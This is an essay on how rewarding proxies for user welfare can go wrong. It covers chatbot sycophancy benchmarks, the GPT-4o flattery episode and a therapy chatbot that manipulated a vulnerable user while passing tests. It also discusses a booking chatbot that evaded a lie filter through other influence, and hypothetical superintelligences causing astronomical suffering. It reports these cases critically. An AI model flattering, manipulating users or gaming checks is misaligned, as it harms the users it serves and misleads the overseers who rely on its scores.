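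Researchers took messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and rewrote some of them to make rule violations more likely. The resulting test had 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks, and another language model judged whether each reply broke a rule. In April 2026 the best model tested, GPT-5.5, failed 27.2% of the checks. By September the lowest failure rate was 13.8%, from xAI's Grok-4.7. Nineteen months earlier, xAI's Grok-3 had failed 67.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, although both are more capable than Grok-4.7 on general tests. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to think barely changed its failure rate.

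These figures don't show how often chatbots mistreat ordinary users. Huang and colleagues kept only messages that had led at least one older model to break a rule, so the test is deliberately hard. A failure means the chatbot behaved in a way that earlier research links to risk, not that anyone was harmed. Many users would also dispute some of the code's judgements. Under the code, a chatbot shouldn't say "we" in a way that implies it is human, but the people in the EIBench comparisons seemed to like that way of talking.

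The test's opening messages were already public when Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came out, so the models' makers could have trained on them. As a check, Huang and colleagues had kept 229 longer conversations private. The two models failed more often on these than on the public test, at 20.1% and 24.0%, but still ranked first and second. Memorising the public messages therefore can't explain the improvement. But the private conversations have the same rules, source and main judge as the public test, so a model that had learned to satisfy that judge would do well on both.

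### Would a welfare score be one more proxy?

If a company rewarded a chatbot only for passing the checks in EUDAIMONIA, the result could be a chatbot that helps almost nobody. A chatbot that answered every message by stating that it is a computer program and suggesting that the user call a friend would pass almost every check, because the code lists only things that a chatbot should avoid.

A list of prohibitions is still safer to train on than a rating. A chatbot can always find a more pleasing answer, but once it breaks no rules, it has nothing more to gain from them, so they won't keep pushing it towards stranger behaviour. Rules can therefore counterbalance user approval, as OpenAI's sycophancy score seems meant to do. The booking experiment shows the limit of this approach, because when the filter punished lies, the chatbot switched to a form of influence that the filter didn't recognise.

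Rewarding a chatbot for how satisfied users are months later would reduce its incentive to flatter, since flattery often disappoints people later. But it would bring back the incentive Carroll and colleagues described, to change what users will want by then. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long conversations improves. They tried conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to show a clear increase in harm.

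This suggests using long-term results mainly to check a chatbot, and keeping them out of its reward. A company could survey a random sample of users a few months later about loneliness, regret and friendships, and compare their answers with those of people who had used a different version or no chatbot. The survey would be slow and expensive, and it would stay independent of the training only if the company never rewarded the chatbot for the answers. Even then, if staff kept choosing whichever version did best in the survey, they would gradually optimise for it, as they did with HH.

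### How close this comes to smiley faces

Yudkowsky's smiley faces and the flattering chatbots both begin with rewarding a sign of something good without making sure that the good thing comes with it. Both can look like successes because the score goes up. The chatbots, however, were rewarded for signs from people who were really pleased, whereas the recogniser in Yudkowsky's example mistook molecules for faces. The chatbot failures are therefore closer to the case of the patient on heroin. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, they are closer to the case of the altered person, because a single conversation left people surer that they had been right.

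Nothing in the GPT-4o episode suggests that the model planned to win approval or hid its aims from OpenAI. Training had strengthened habits that pleased users, much as Turner's account predicts, and users noticed the flattery almost at once. The therapy chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment comes closer to what Yudkowsky feared, since it behaved well with almost everyone and passed standard tests. But it could pass them without knowing it was being tested, because they included nobody like Pedro.

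In the GPT-4o case, any planning was done by the company. Staff compared several versions, saw which one brought users back, and released it despite their colleagues' doubts. A model that only has habits can therefore end up being selected for a high score, because the people who choose between models are pursuing one. Unlike Yudkowsky's machine, those people could also decide that the score was misleading them, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

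## Could the result be worse than extinction?

Nobody could withdraw a superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky and Bostrom imagined, the way OpenAI withdrew a flattering chatbot within days. Writers on AI usually compare a failure on that scale with human extinction. An AI indifferent to people might kill everyone while collecting raw materials, and then nobody would be left to suffer. An AI with a goal based on happiness may have a reason to keep people in existence, and their lives could be worse than not existing.

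### What anyone would feel

The table sorts the imagined failures by what anybody in them would experience.

| What the machine counts | How it might get more | What anyone would feel | Compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything shaped like a smile | Mannequins or molecular smileys | Nothing | The same, if the machine uses up the people |
| Smiles on living people | Forced smiles | Possibly pain and terror | Worse, if the suffering is severe and lasts |
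| Activity in the brain's pleasure centres | Electrodes or drugs | Bliss, or only craving | Better for a hedonist if it is bliss, perhaps worse if it is craving |
| People's satisfaction with their lives | Altered brains | Contentment with a poor life | Disputed |
| Minds that fit the machine's idea of happiness | Vast numbers of new minds | Anything from joy to misery | Possibly much worse |

A machine could force people to smile without being cruel, because their feelings don't affect its score. Suppose a forced smile takes 1 unit of resources and an anaesthetic takes 0.01. With 100 units, the machine can produce 100 smiles from people in pain or 99 from people who feel nothing, so it leaves out the anaesthetic. If it counts only living people, it also has a reason to stop them from killing themselves.

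A better recogniser can make the outcome worse. If the machine accepts any smile, it doesn't need people, because mannequins take fewer resources to make. If it accepts only living human faces, it might still grow faces without brains, much as Yudkowsky's machine copies the face it has wired. But if it accepts only conscious people, it has to keep them conscious, and they may suffer if it still ignores how they feel. The danger falls again only when the machine can measure feelings correctly and takes them into account.

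### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, calls this kind of failure a *near miss*, meaning an AI whose goals come close to human values but differ in a way that makes the outcome terrible. The term can mislead, because in accident reports a near miss is an incident in which nobody got hurt. Tomasik worries that an AI whose only goal is making paperclips would have no reason to create anything like a person, while one that has nearly learned to value people might create a great many.

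People already cause smaller near misses. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free. Their concern for animals has created a trade in which hunters trap animals for release, keep them in terrible conditions and often catch them again afterwards.

Tomasik suggests that the risk of a near miss follows something like the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises nothing at a rate of 0% or 100% and most at some rate in between. Without research on giving AI human values, there would be no near misses, because AI would miss those values completely. There would also be none if the research were perfect. Nobody knows where between these extremes the risk peaks. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records that Muehlhauser wondered in 2013 how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" were distributed around friendly ones. He expected to find out only by trying to build such systems.

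Tomasik's example closest to Hibbard's plan is MisconfiguredMinds. People ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The creatures it builds have slightly abnormal brains and may have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, describes an earlier version. Programmers specify conditions that are meant to be good for human-like beings, but a mistake makes the conditions bad, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with "these poor creatures".

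This is the same kind of error as counting molecular smileys as smiles, except that the things the AI wrongly counts as happy can suffer. As with the smileys, the AI might know that people would disagree and do it anyway.

Tomasik contrasts this with SignFlip, in which an AI has a perfect description of human values but an error reverses it, so that the AI pursues whatever people hate most. He thinks MisconfiguredMinds would contain far less suffering with the same resources. An AI that aims at suffering will search for the worst experiences it can produce, whereas in MisconfiguredMinds the suffering is incidental, and some of the minds might have tolerable lives.

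MisconfiguredMinds could be worse if the AI cared about more kinds of creatures. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by Tomasik's rough estimate, an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed to simulate one person. If a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a human's, those 28 cows could contain 2.8 times as much suffering as the person. Sutskever suggested building an AI that cares for all sentient life. Such an AI would therefore need an especially accurate idea of what makes each kind of creature happy.

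Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, place such failures in a wider class called *suffering risks*, or s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Forcing smiles on the 8 billion people alive today would be horrific but might not qualify, since people and animals have suffered for a very long time, and farmers slaughtered about 68 billion animals in 2012 alone. The scale becomes astronomical if the machine creates new minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ of them. If one in a trillion of those minds were in agony, they would outnumber everyone alive today by more than a thousand to one.

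### Is a near miss worse than a complete miss?

Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds may share enough human values to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture, while an AI that cares only about paperclips would simulate people in unbearable pain if the results were useful. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand what makes a creature sentient, and so create much less sentience, and perhaps less suffering, than an AI that understood human values perfectly. This is especially plausible if the people whose values it learned weren't very kind. But Tomasik thinks SignFlip could be so terrible that even a tiny chance of it might settle the comparison.

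An AI that fills the galaxy with smileys might also cause suffering, since it would need robots to mine and build for it. Animals seem to have evolved pain because it guides behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor think an AI might give its workers something similar if that were the most efficient way to control them. An AI with modest goals could also cause suffering. Gloor points out that an AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible has few resources left for anything else, while one that only has to protect a single paperclip can use nearly all its resources for planning and simulations, some of which might be able to suffer. Bostrom's machine that makes ten paperclips and then checks them for ever could do the same. Satisficing may therefore limit how many mannequins a machine builds without limiting the suffering it causes.

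DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, considers the worst of these outcomes much less likely than extinction, partly because hardly any agent would want to increase suffering. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, where he calls an AI outcome worse than everyone's quick death a "hyperexistential" catastrophe. He thinks most simple goals would merely kill us, because a fate worse than death requires an AI that singles out particular terrible outcomes. This is a good argument about SignFlip. It is weaker against forced smiles, because a machine that needs conscious people and ignores what they feel could cause suffering without aiming to.

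### Which goals are most dangerous?

Subtracting pain from the score would give the machine that forces smiles a reason to use the anaesthetic. It wouldn't help the creatures in MisconfiguredMinds if the AI mistook their misery for happiness. It would also add a new danger, because a machine with a description of suffering could try to cause it if an error reversed its goal.

Such errors do occur. DiGiovanni cites a case in which OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid outputs people disliked, but a bug made the training reward them instead. The bug did little harm, and engineers would presumably check a superintelligence more carefully. The table, which extends Tomasik's comparison of moral theories, shows how much the choice of goal matters for each kind of error.

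| Goal | If the AI misjudges which minds are happy | If an error reverses the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Create happiness | Creates vast numbers of minds that may be miserable | Eliminates happiness, perhaps by killing everyone |
| Create happiness and prevent suffering | Does much the same, because it doesn't recognise the misery | Creates as much suffering as it can |
| Prevent suffering | Creates no new minds, but has a reason to kill existing ones | Creates as much suffering as it can |

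No goal in the table is safe against both errors. Tomasik remarks, half seriously, that the danger of a reversed goal may be the only good argument for caring about happiness but not about suffering. A simple smile counter has the same advantage, because if an error reversed its goal, it could reach the lowest possible count by leaving nobody to smile.

Yudkowsky proposes keeping early AIs from containing a full description of human values, especially of anything people consider worse than death. For instance, people labelling examples could give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. He also considered adding a decoy to the AI's goal, which would rank a harmless event, such as writing a certain code on a piece of paper, as the worst thing that could happen. If the goal were reversed, the AI would then cover the universe with paper bearing that code. He rejected the idea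 because a properly working AI would see that the decoy served no other purpose and delete it.

Hibbard's 2004 proposal to count dead people at the lowest possible score happens to work much like Yudkowsky's shared label. With scores from −1 to 1, a machine with a reversed goal could do no better than kill everyone, so it would gain nothing from torture. But the same scoring would lead a machine with the intended goal to keep a woman alive in agony at −0.9 rather than let her die at −1, even if death would be a mercy. A reader of Yudkowsky's article made the same objection to his proposal, saying that his AI would refuse a severely ill person who was begging to die.

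Rewarding the machine for creating new beings adds the most to the possible scale of harm. A machine that adds up everyone's happiness can always raise its total by creating more minds, and if it is wrong about whether they are happy, it repeats the mistake in each one. Even a correct measure of happiness may not prevent suffering. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that maximises happiness minus suffering and accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Spending a year designing robots that can't suffer would lose about 3 × 10²¹ potential lives, so the AI might send robots that do suffer. Gloor guesses that an AI willing to compromise could avoid most of this suffering by giving up no more than about 15% of the happiness it could create.

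The fixed list of people in Hibbard's later design avoids this incentive, though it somewhat disadvantages future generations. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for an AI that might be slightly wrong about happiness, at least until people have had time to check what it counts as a happy mind.

### Pleasure, consent and consciousness

People who agree about what would happen may still disagree about whether it is worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor use a calculation in which a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and no life as 0. If a machine forces smiles on 6 billion people and leaves 4 billion in bliss, the total is −2 billion, which is worse than an empty world. If the numbers are reversed, the total is +2 billion. Some people would reject the second result because they think no amount of happiness makes up for torture. Others hold that happiness is only the absence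 of suffering, and that craving is a kind of suffering. On that view, a person who frantically presses a button without enjoying it is badly off. A person in perfect bliss is fine, but creating more blissful people achieves nothing.

Sotala and Gloor argue that if an individual can suffer a fate worse than death, a civilisation can too. They cite a survey in which most of the seriously ill hospital patients considered conditions such as incontinence or dependence on a feeding tube worse than death. As they acknowledge, people were mostly imagining these conditions, and imagination can be a poor guide. For example, most of the locked-in patients who gave Bruno and colleagues usable answers called themselves happy. People who choose euthanasia are better evidence, because they are judging the lives they already have. But if a machine had wired someone's face into a smile, she could neither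 tell us whether she found her life worse than death nor act on that judgment.

Consent matters most when a machine has altered people to be content. They aren't suffering, so their situation isn't an s-risk, however many of them there are. Someone who believes in a right to autonomy can still say that the machine wronged them, and a hedonist can say that it did them good. But their lives are worse than extinction only if a contented life without autonomy is worse than no life at all, which is much harder to defend than the claim that the machine should have left them alone.

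The largest possible number of sufferers depends on whether computers can be conscious. If only biological creatures can feel, a machine can create only as many sufferers as it can grow and feed. If simple programs can suffer, even an indifferent AI might create enormous numbers of them by accident. Suffering in a computer could also be hard to notice. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company that runs a digital copy of a human brain, called Emma, and tries to keep her out of states that correspond to pain in humans. The company has an incentive to prevent Emma from appearing to suffer, whether or not she does. If it trained her to seem cheerful, it would remove the evidence that something was wrong. An AI that learned what happiness looks like from minds like hers might then fill the universe with minds that seem happy but are suffering.
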